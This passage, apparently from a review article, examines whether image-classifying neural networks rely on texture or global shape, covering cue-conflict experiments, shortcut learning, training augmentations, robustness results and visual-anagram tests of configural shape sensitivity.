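| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that repainting removes local texture cues and forces a network to integrate information over long distances. The BagNets' drop in accuracy supports the claim about texture. The claim about long distances is less certain, because BagNet-33 still had the correct label in its top five for nearly half the repainted images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Local shape cues can survive repainting, since brushwork covers a beak but leaves much of its outline. ResNet-50's lead of 30 points shows that features wider than 33 pixels help a great deal, but these could be parts of an object, such as a wheel or a whole head, rather than its global shape. This may be why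 Baker and colleagues found no sign of global shape in a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images.

Geirhos and colleagues started from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet, since this gave better results. Some of that earlier learning may have survived the 60 passes through the repainted images, so the last column is not clear evidence that features learned from paintings transfer almost perfectly to photographs.

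### Accuracy, detection and damaged images

Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. They measured each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs and also used it as the basis of an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it. Higher detection scores are better. The last column gives the error on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. Lower error is better.

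| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| Repainted images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs alone | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

The network in the last row beat the ordinary one on every measure. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that shape helps detection because the correct box follows an object's outline. But the network trained only on repainted images had a much stronger shape bias than the ordinary network and was no better at detection. The networks trained on mixtures did best, but they also had more training than the ordinary network, which could explain at least part of a gain as small as 0.6 points on ImageNet.

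The results for damaged images are similarly mixed. On one set of distortions, which included noise and reduced contrast, the network trained on repainted images clearly outperformed the ordinary one and came close to people on everything except blur, although it had not been trained on such distortions. On ImageNet-C, its error was slightly higher overall. It was lower for random noise (71.2 against 79.8) but higher for out-of-focus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and altered brightness (79.0 against 56.6). Brightening a photograph hardly changes the shapes in it, so the brightness result is surprising for a network that classifies by shape. Part of the explanation is that the score also counts images that the network would have misclassified undamaged, and this network's accuracy on undamaged images had fallen by 16 points.

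Training on both sets lowered the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. The original study's evidence for robustness therefore comes largely from training on varied images, and it is not clear that shape bias caused the robustness.

### Crops, colours and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for less drastic changes with the same effect. They first asked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shapes and textures, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture.

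Hermann and colleagues' cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters made of many small copies of another letter. An H made of small Es has the "shape" H and the "texture" E. Since both are letters, the two classification tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer images and with less training. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned the small letters more easily, as expected. Convolutional networks can evidently learn larger shapes when the labels require it, so Hermann and colleagues looked to ImageNet training for the source of the texture bias.

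Random cropping was one suspected cause of texture bias. Standard training cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of a photograph's area and resizes it to 224 pixels. A small rectangle from a photograph of a dog may contain only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "dog". When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 points in all four networks they tested. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7% because random crops also reduce overfitting.

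Other changes to the training images made surface appearance a less reliable cue. Adding random noise to half of the images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, distorting their colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring them raised it to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect. Hermann and colleagues chose colour distortion, blur and noise partly because people see objects in far more varied light than typical photograph collections contain. The effects accumulated when the researchers combined the changes. Each row below adds one change to those above it. The "shape" and "texture" columns give the shares of all cue-conflict images that the network classified by each cue, and the last two columns give top-1 accuracy.

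| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
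| + changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The network classified about 60% of the images by either shape or texture in both the first and last rows, and shape answers replaced texture answers almost one for one, so these gains did not come merely from getting worse at texture. Colour distortion and blur also did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

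Accuracy on sketches stopped improving once shape bias reached 48.7%. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Shape bias can therefore increase, even through more shape answers, without the network getting better at recognising objects by shape alone.

### Training objective and architecture

ImageNet has many dog breeds with similar outlines, so learning its labels might push a network towards texture. Hermann and colleagues tested this with networks trained on unlabelled photographs. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the layers after them on the ImageNet labels.

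Networks trained to tell whether a photograph was upright, upside down or on its side had a higher shape bias than networks given ordinary training. The figures were 47.0% against 29.8% for AlexNet and 32.3% against 21.9% for ResNet-50. But the rotation-trained ResNet-50 gave hardly any more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%) and far fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), so it had mainly lost its ability to use texture. Textures such as fur look much the same at any angle, which makes them useless for judging rotation.

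SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar activity for differently altered copies of one photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. Most of that bias seems to come from the alterations, because shape bias reached 40.4% when Hermann and colleagues applied them in ordinary training with labels.

Architecture mattered less than the training images. A version of ResNet-50 with attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content, in place of its small filters scored 20.2%, against 23.2% for the comparable standard network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The highest-scoring one has recurrent connections, which Baker and colleagues thought might be necessary for global shape, but it still usually classified by texture. In a smaller experiment with 16 categories, networks also gave more shape answers when training changed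 their weights in larger steps.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to change cue use without retraining the filters. In ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, they spread out the positions that the pooling step compares. With a dilation of 2, a 3-by-3 window skips every other position, so its nine values come from a 5-by-5 area. They retrained only the final layer, on six small image datasets. For comparison, they included an existing network trained on ImageNet with widely spaced filters.

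| Images | Standard network | Spread-out pooling | Spread-out filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues describe the spread-out pooling as a way to induce shape bias with little computation. But accuracy rose on only two of the six collections, and it fell on sketches, which contain the least texture. They recommend the method for collections that score above 0.8 on a measure of how little an image changes when a filter smooths away its fine detail. Four of the six score that high, and accuracy rose on two of those four.

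They also did not test the altered network on images with conflicting cues, so its shape bias is unknown. A standard ResNeXt-50 has only one pooling step of this type, near the input. By the rule given earlier, the change widens every later unit's receptive field by just 4 pixels, which is unlikely to take in much more of an object's overall shape. The loss on dog breeds may have occurred simply because the frozen filters now receive input they were not trained for.

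The network with spread-out filters is better evidence that the most useful cue depends on the task. It was more accurate than the standard network on sketches, silhouettes and faces, but much less accurate on dog breeds, where the coat often distinguishes one class from another.

### Shortcuts and intended rules

Researchers often call a network's use of texture a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the term a definition and illustrated it with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the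 objects were and not what they looked like. (It was a fully connected network. The design of a convolutional network would have prevented this particular mistake.)

They sorted decision rules by the images on which the rules work.

| Type of rule | Example | Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
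| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Use the object's position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Use the object's shape | Works | Works | Works |

Researchers usually test a network by randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. If the stars and moons in a collection consistently differ in position and size as well as shape, a network can classify every test image correctly using any of the three cues. Even a perfect score can't show which one it uses, so out-of-distribution images are needed to find out. Tests with such images still mainly catch the shortcuts that their designers thought of. Randomising the objects' size, for example, would reveal a network that counts pixels but not one that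 uses position.

The usual training objective puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple rule that works, even if that rule is not the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advised against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain its performance. They borrowed this principle from animal psychology and gave the example of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls until experimenters found that they were smelling the paint.

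Their view of texture is more moderate than the label "shortcut" suggests. They call texture an important attribute of an object, and see a problem only when a network defines the object by texture alone and ignores its other attributes. On this view, a network that used both fur and outline to recognise a cat would not have this problem.

### When texture is the better cue

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of cats and elephants. The surface matches the label in 950 of them, and the outline matches in 900. The surface might not match for hairless cats, and the outline might not match for animals curled up asleep. If the two kinds of exception occur independently, the pictures divide as follows.

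| | Shape points to the correct label | Shape points to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Texture points to the correct label | 855 | 95 |
| Texture points to the wrong label | 45 | 5 |

A network that uses only texture gets 95% right, and one that uses only shape gets 90%. One might expect a network that uses both to do better, but it cannot if each cue simply points to one animal or the other. The cues disagree in 140 pictures, and texture is right in 95 of those, so the best policy is to follow texture whenever they disagree. That gives exactly the same answers as ignoring shape. (Real cues can be more or less clear, which would leave some room for improvement.)

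On new pictures of the same kind, the texture network would be more accurate than the shape network, at 95% against 90%. If someone repainted every animal at random, the texture network would drop to 50% and the shape network would stay at 90%. If someone instead bent all the outlines beyond recognition, the shape network would drop to 50% and the texture network would stay at 95%. Texture or shape is therefore a shortcut only if the network has to work on images in which that cue changes.

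*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut in a way that does not depend on the choice of test. It separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and calls a feature a shortcut if it is easier to extract but less predictive than an alternative. By that definition, texture is not a shortcut in the example, because it is the more predictive cue. Texture would be a shortcut if the percentages were reversed and it were also easier to extract.

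Hermann and colleagues showed that networks learn shortcuts based on cues that take up more of the image. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours each predicted the label imperfectly. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on its colour more than an ideal classifier would, even if that colour was the less predictive of the two. They suggest that textures and backgrounds have the same advantage because they fill so much of an image. This fits Tartaglini and colleagues' finding that networks chose shape more often once the textured background had faded.

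They also worked out which feature should have more influence in a simplified two-layer network. Let $a$ be the strength of a feature in the input, and let $\mu$ be the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, measured in standard deviations of the feature. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 95% of the time has $\mu = 1.64$. The less reliable feature therefore dominates if it is more than about 1.3 times as strong, whereas strength would not affect an ideal classifier. Networks without a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, do not have this bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little information about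 its size.

Shape and texture are hard to compare as predictors of ImageNet labels, because the comparison requires classifiers that each use only one of them. The closest available figures suggest that local evidence predicts the labels at least as well as shape does. BagNet-33 reached 86.4% top-5 accuracy on photographs, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on repainted images. These accuracies are rough estimates of how well each cue predicts labels, because BagNets can use small shapes and repainting can damage contours.

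Texture seems to be a valid cue for naming objects in photographs like those in ImageNet. It makes sense to call it a shortcut if the aim is to recognise objects as people do, including in sketches, in paintings and with unusual surfaces. The cue-conflict test doesn't show which aim is right. In their 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended answer, but participants in the 2018 cue-conflict experiment were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

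### Does shape bias make networks robust?

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that shape bias has a practical benefit. They suggested that it makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow distort an object's surface texture more easily than its shape. Training on Stylized-ImageNet cannot test this on its own, because repainting the images increases shape bias and also exposes the network to a huge variety of images, and either could make the network more robust.

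*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* compared ResNet-18 networks trained on photographs, repainted images or edge maps from 20 ImageNet classes. Edge maps are white contours on black, with no texture or style. The networks trained on altered images also had a second round of training that included ordinary photographs. Out of 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained only on photographs classified 63 by shape, the one trained on repainted images 144, and the one trained on edge maps 155. Randomly rescaling the edge-map network's feature maps while it trained on photographs raised its count to 193.

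Training on repainted images consistently improved how well networks coped with damaged images, but training on edge maps did not, though those networks should have coped best if shape bias caused robustness. When the researchers tried other training images, edge maps repainted in the style of paintings gave the strongest shape bias. Blending those images with the original photographs gave the greatest robustness, although it restored the original textures and greatly reduced shape bias. The researchers concluded that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

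This is good evidence that a stronger shape bias is not enough. It is weaker evidence that shape is irrelevant, because a network can use shape in more than one way. Noise and blur badly damage thin contours, and a network that learned from edge maps may depend on them. The study also used only 20 classes and one small architecture.

In another of its experiments, the researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scale and offset that it applies to each filter's output. This considerably increased shape bias on repainted images and robustness on damaged images. The ordinary network must already have had features useful for both and given them little weight. Baker and colleagues' retraining on circles and squares had supported the same conclusion.

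In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, images in other media such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial examples. No single bias, including shape bias, predicted performance across all four groups.

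On ordinary photographs, networks with more shape bias were less accurate, with no clear exceptions. Large improvements on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks usually get wrong, occurred only in networks with a strong texture bias. But texture bias did not guarantee success on ImageNet-A, since the network with the lowest shape bias, 0.13, was 10.4% less accurate than the best one, whose shape bias was 0.17. On the remaining tests, networks trained to resist adversarial examples often followed a different trend from the other networks, so a correlation found in one group may disappear or reverse in the other.

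The relation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy can reverse depending on which networks are compared. Shape bias rose with accuracy across the 16 architectures that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, but fell with accuracy across Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, which shared one architecture. Better architectures may extract every cue more effectively, while many of the training methods that increase shape bias do so by making texture less useful, which lowers accuracy on photographs where texture is a reliable cue.

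## Tests of whole-object arrangement in newer networks

Shape bias rose even in networks whose designers were trying only to make them more accurate. By 2023, the highest scores on cue-conflict images matched or exceeded those of people, so it became more important to learn whether a high score requires global shape.

### Rising scores on cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people again in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), using 17 sets of out-of-distribution images. The best networks now outperformed people on most of the sets, and training on very large image collections helped most. But networks and people still tended to get different images wrong.

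Many newer networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers. In self-attention, the network compares each patch's list with those of all the other patches and replaces it with a weighted average in which the best-matching patches count most. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner in one layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

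*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found that transformers were less biased towards local texture than convolutional networks. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists a shape bias of 21.4% for ResNet-50 and 37.7%, 43.1% and 53.8% for a small, medium and large transformer. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for a far larger transformer.

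*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports the highest shape bias, 99%, for Google's text-to-image model Imagen, slightly above the 95.9% for people. A text-to-image model is trained to remove noise from images with the help of a caption, and experimenters can use this ability to classify images. They add noise to a test image, have the model estimate that noise once for each possible label, and choose the label whose caption gives the best estimate.

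Imagen differs from an ordinary classifier in its architecture, size and training data as well as in learning to generate images, so comparing the two does not by itself show that generative training teaches a network about shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wolff and colleagues that partly reproduced the advantage of generative models by removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's input. Hermann and colleagues' results with blur are consistent with this finding.

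Chang Ortega and colleagues then varied the training goal while keeping everything else fixed. Their network produces a score $f(x)_y$ for image $x$ and each label $y$. The usual formula turns the scores into label probabilities, and the same scores also give a measure of how probable the image itself is:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_{y} e^{f(x)_y}$$

Suppose a network with two labels gives one image scores of 5 and 1 and another image scores of 2 and −2. Both images get the same label probabilities, 98.2% and 1.8%, because these depend only on the difference between the scores. But the exponentials of the scores sum to 151.1 for the first image and 7.5 for the second, so the network assigns the first image about 20 times the probability of the second. Ordinary training doesn't use this sum. Generative training adjusts it to fit the training images, which requires the network to learn about more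 than the boundaries between classes.

The researchers trained 11 versions of the network, with objectives ranging from pure classification to pure generation. Generative training can raise shape bias, but shape bias was closest to the human level at an intermediate mixture, where the network was also most similar to people on the other measures. Altering the test images to raise the probability the network assigned them also produced more shape answers, without retraining.

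Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues raised a model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, though none of the models they tested reached the human level. The weights stayed the same, so the model had information about both cues, and the prompt influenced which one decided the answer. In Geirhos and colleagues' original experiment, by contrast, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to report the texture.

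### Shape bias without global shape

Kim and colleagues' comparison with edge drawings and silhouettes had already suggested that small contours may be enough for a high score on cue-conflict images.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that training a network on repainted images raised the score about as much as leaving the network unchanged and whitening the textured backgrounds of the test images. Whitening a background teaches the network nothing about shape, so a similar gain from training does not necessarily mean that the network has learned more about shape.

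Wen and colleagues examined which pixels most affected the output of a ResNet-50 trained with repainted images. They calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the probability of the chosen class, then averaged the results over several noisy copies of the image. For an owl, the most influential pixels clustered around an eye. An eye keeps its form in almost any painting style, so a network could learn to ignore style by relying on eyes. These maps are only suggestive, because they show where small changes have the largest effect but not how the network combines information from those places. Testing for global shape requires changing the arrangement of an object's parts without changing the parts.

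### Silhouettes with a reversed lower half

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested whole-object arrangement with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette horizontally through the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. An altered bear still has a bear's head and legs, but the legs face the wrong way. Because this procedure makes only one cut, it damages much less of the contour than the scrambling used on the 2018 silhouettes.

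People became less accurate on the altered animals, while the convolutional networks did about as well as before. Networks with training or architecture meant to be more brain-like were also insensitive to the arrangement. This is better evidence than the 2018 study's test with six scrambled silhouettes, because a loss of local detail cannot explain the networks' insensitivity to the change.

Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape leaves it unchanged, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. The objection that silhouettes are unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs still applies.

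Related work describes an outline as a sum of waves running around it. Low-frequency waves capture the broad form, such as a long body on short legs, and high-frequency waves capture small bumps and corners. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* reports that people are much more sensitive to the low frequencies. It compares 68 people with a ResNet-50 and two transformers on silhouettes from nine animal categories.

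In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) compared changes that preserve the relations between a figure's parts with changes that alter them. If a figure has a short bar above a long one, for example, moving the short bar slightly to the side leaves it above the long bar, whereas moving it underneath changes the relation between them. The researchers controlled the size of these changes and measured how different the altered figures seemed to people and how much the changes affected activity inside convolutional networks.

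The number of changed relations best predicted people's judgements. The networks were about equally sensitive to every kind of change, including those that left all the relations intact. Their responses reflected the rearrangement, but no more strongly than a shift in position. Training the networks on objects that could be told apart only by their relations did not make them generally more sensitive to relations. This weakens the idea that networks lack human-like shape perception only because classifying ordinary photographs never requires it.

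### Picking out the intact photograph

Wen and colleagues tested sensitivity to global structure without asking for labels. They made two altered versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs using Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, which preserves local patterns but rearranges them. People saw all three images for 0.8 seconds and chose the one that differed most from the other two. The correct answer was the original photograph, which people would pick 33% of the time by guessing.

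For a network, the researchers compared the activity that the images produced in its final layer. If $F(I_i)$ is the list of activities for image $i$, the image's distance from the other two is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} \left(1 - \frac{F(I_i) \cdot F(I_j)}{\lVert F(I_i) \rVert \, \lVert F(I_j) \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction measures similarity and equals 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Distance is 1 minus similarity. Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.6 to one altered version and 0.5 to the other, and the altered versions have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. The original's average distance is (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45. The altered versions' averages are 0.35 and 0.40, so the network correctly picks the original, which has the largest average distance.

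| | Training | Shape bias | Original picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| Small transformer | Labels | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Medium transformer | Labels | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| Large transformer | Labels | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| Medium transformer | DINO, no labels | not tested | 74.9% |
| Medium transformer | Masked autoencoder, no labels | not tested | 93.7% |

DINO trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches. Across 16,800 trials, 32 people picked out the original 85.5% of the time.

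Shape bias rose steadily with size in the three transformers trained on labels, but their scores on the new test did not. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images had the highest shape bias in the comparison, yet it picked out the original only 52.6% of the time, much less often than the ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 that Wen and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and repainted photographs did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 73.3%. Training on repainted images therefore doesn't always make a network less sensitive to structure, but it doesn't seem to help much either.

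The test has a serious weakness. The same program made both altered images, so a network could pick out the original by detecting traces of that program instead of the disrupted structure. This may partly explain why the masked autoencoder beat people. It learned to reproduce pixels, which ought to make it sensitive to fine detail of all kinds.

The same doubt applies to Wen and colleagues' training method. They added 1,000 classes of disrupted images to the usual 1,000 classes, so that a ResNet-50 had to separate "owl" from "disrupted owl". The trained network picked out the original 98.6% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that it had learned global structure, and its sensitivity maps did cover more of the object. But on repainted photographs, which keep an object's form and change its surface, its top-1 accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 26.1% for the ordinary network. Learning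 to recognise objects by their overall form should have improved that score at least slightly.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Each of Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently on a 4×4 grid. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Using these pairs avoids comparing natural images with altered ones.

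A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, made both pictures at once. At each step, it estimated the noise in the picture using a prompt for a wolf, then estimated the noise in the rearranged picture using a prompt for an elephant. The researchers moved the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places and added it to the first. Repeating this many times produced a set of pieces that showed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The prompts specified simple black paint on a grey background, which kept the surface similar for every animal.

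Suppose a network scores each of the 16 pieces separately and adds up the results, giving 12 points for "wolf" and 9 for "elephant". It labels the wolf picture correctly. Moving the pieces into the elephant arrangement doesn't change their scores, so the totals are still 12 and 9 and the network labels that picture "wolf" too. Such a network can't label both pictures correctly, whatever scores it gives the pieces, because the totals are always the same for both.

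Doshi and colleagues therefore count a pair only if the network gets both pictures right:

$$CSS = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The configural shape score is the share of the 72 pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. A network that adds up evidence from whole pieces would score 0. Random guessing among the nine possible animals would get both pictures right in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%.

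| Network | Training | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |

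The best of the 86 networks performed nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second and chose from nine icons. ImageNet accuracy explains little of the difference between networks. ViT-B/16 solved 17 pairs and the SigLIP network solved 56, although their ImageNet accuracies are similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%.

Three methods that substantially raised shape bias made little or no difference to the configural shape score. Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on repainted images, networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and networks that pass on only the strongest activity in each layer. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each explains less than half of the variation in the other.

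### How well the anagrams isolate arrangement

Real networks also take in the borders between pieces, which differ between the two pictures. By the same kind of count as for shuffled photographs, about three-quarters of BagNet-33's patches would cross one of these borders. Doshi and colleagues argue from the BagNets' near-chance scores that border features are not enough to solve the anagrams.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because BagNets may do badly on any painting in simple black brushwork, since they benefit so much from texture in photographs. If they cannot recognise a normal painted wolf, their failure on the anagrams is weak evidence about the borders. Testing them on ordinary paintings in the same style would show whether they can.

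There are two smaller gaps as well. The networks received only the central 224×224 pixels of each 256×256 picture, so the pieces around the edge lost a strip, and rearranging the pieces changes which ones are cropped. Doshi and colleagues also mention rotating pieces, which changes the response of any filter sensitive to orientation. Neither gap seems large enough to explain a score of 78%.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Suppose a network recognises 41% of the pictures, and its success on one picture of a pair is independent of its success on the other. It would get both right in about 0.41 × 0.41, or 17%, of the pairs, which is ResNet-50's score. A network that relied on the pieces could also recognise 41% of the pictures, but it would get far fewer pairs right, because when it recognised the wolf it would usually miss the elephant. Comparing accuracy on single pictures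 with accuracy on pairs would show whether a network is misled by the pieces or unused to the style.

The leading networks learned from very large collections that probably include many drawings and paintings, which would help them with the style as well as the arrangement. The same advantage might explain why the configural shape score predicts other abilities. The score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and 0.76 with reliance on the object rather than the background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The score's correlations are strong, but many of the 86 networks are close relatives that differ mainly in size, so the effective sample is smaller than 86.

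### What convolutional networks can learn about arrangement

Farahat and colleagues provide the main evidence that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. They used hand-drawn sketches from 125 classes, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. They scrambled a network's features instead of its input, which avoided the artificial edges that come from shuffling tiles.

The researchers first trained a base network whose receptive fields were, for example, 11 pixels wide, and then froze it. For each position in an image, this network produced a list of features describing a small patch. A second network took these lists as input and learned to combine neighbouring ones. In one version, the lists stayed in their original positions, and in another, the researchers rearranged them in the same way for every image.

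When the lists were in their original positions, the second network raised accuracy a lot on sketches but only a little on the animals and ImageNet. Rearranging the lists reduced the gain on sketches and eliminated it on the other two collections. A version of the second network that could not combine positions barely improved accuracy, so the gain did not come from having more layers.

The rearrangement was always the same, so it destroyed no information, and a network with a connection between every pair of positions could in principle have undone it. But a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions first, and these now held features that had not originally been next to each other. The result therefore shows that the second network had been using the relations between nearby features, which Farahat and colleagues had set out to establish.

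They also scrambled the features at random after training. Accuracy fell sharply on sketches, much less on animals, and by an intermediate amount on ImageNet. Moving features only to neighbouring positions did far less harm, so the disturbance caused by moving features probably does not explain the loss on its own.

ImageNet's intermediate result averages over large differences between classes. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after scrambling by its score before. For the network that started from 11-pixel patches, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes, but only from 0.61 to 0.96 across the animals. Scrambling least affected classes such as zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, and most affected classes such as water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. One network can thus recognise a zebra from its stripes and a water tower from the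 arrangement of its parts.

Even so, the relations these networks learn do not span the whole object. On sketches, which show only shape, accuracy improved little once the base network's receptive fields exceeded 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks learn arrangement up to an intermediate scale, such as the layout of a face, but not global shape.

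The researchers found further support by cropping images until a network could no longer recognise them. Networks with wide receptive fields could recognise smaller crops, such as just a zebra's face. That fits the idea that these networks had learned larger features, each informative enough by itself. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other networks, because the researchers enlarged each crop to full size, so an 11-pixel window covered even less of the face than before.

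### Standard training and what an architecture can learn

Farahat and colleagues' results are less opposed to Baker and Elder's than they first appear. Baker and Elder tested networks after standard training and found no sensitivity to a reversed lower half. Farahat and colleagues' most striking results come from networks trained on sketches, and show what a convolutional network can learn without help from surface texture. On animal photographs, similar networks made little use of arrangement. ImageNet training produced some sensitivity to it, chiefly for classes without a distinctive texture. Standard training may do little to make a network learn arrangement for the animals in Baker and Elder's silhouettes.

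It is less clear whether a convolutional network can learn to use an object's whole form. Retraining on circles and squares seems to have taught AlexNet coarser local features. Malhotra and colleagues' networks did not become generally sensitive to relations, even when only relations identified the objects. The sketch networks learned the relations they needed, but those were fairly local. The evidence so far suggests that the right training images can make a convolutional network use larger features, but it does not suggest that they can make the network compare parts across a whole object as people do.

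ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network are transformers with the same basic design, yet they scored 23.6% and 77.8% on the anagrams. A transformer can therefore be sensitive to arrangement, but training on ImageNet labels produces little of that sensitivity. All the networks trained on captions in Doshi and colleagues' comparison were transformers. Testing a convolutional network trained on the same captions would show how much of SigLIP's success depends on self-attention.

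### The best current networks and proposed explanations

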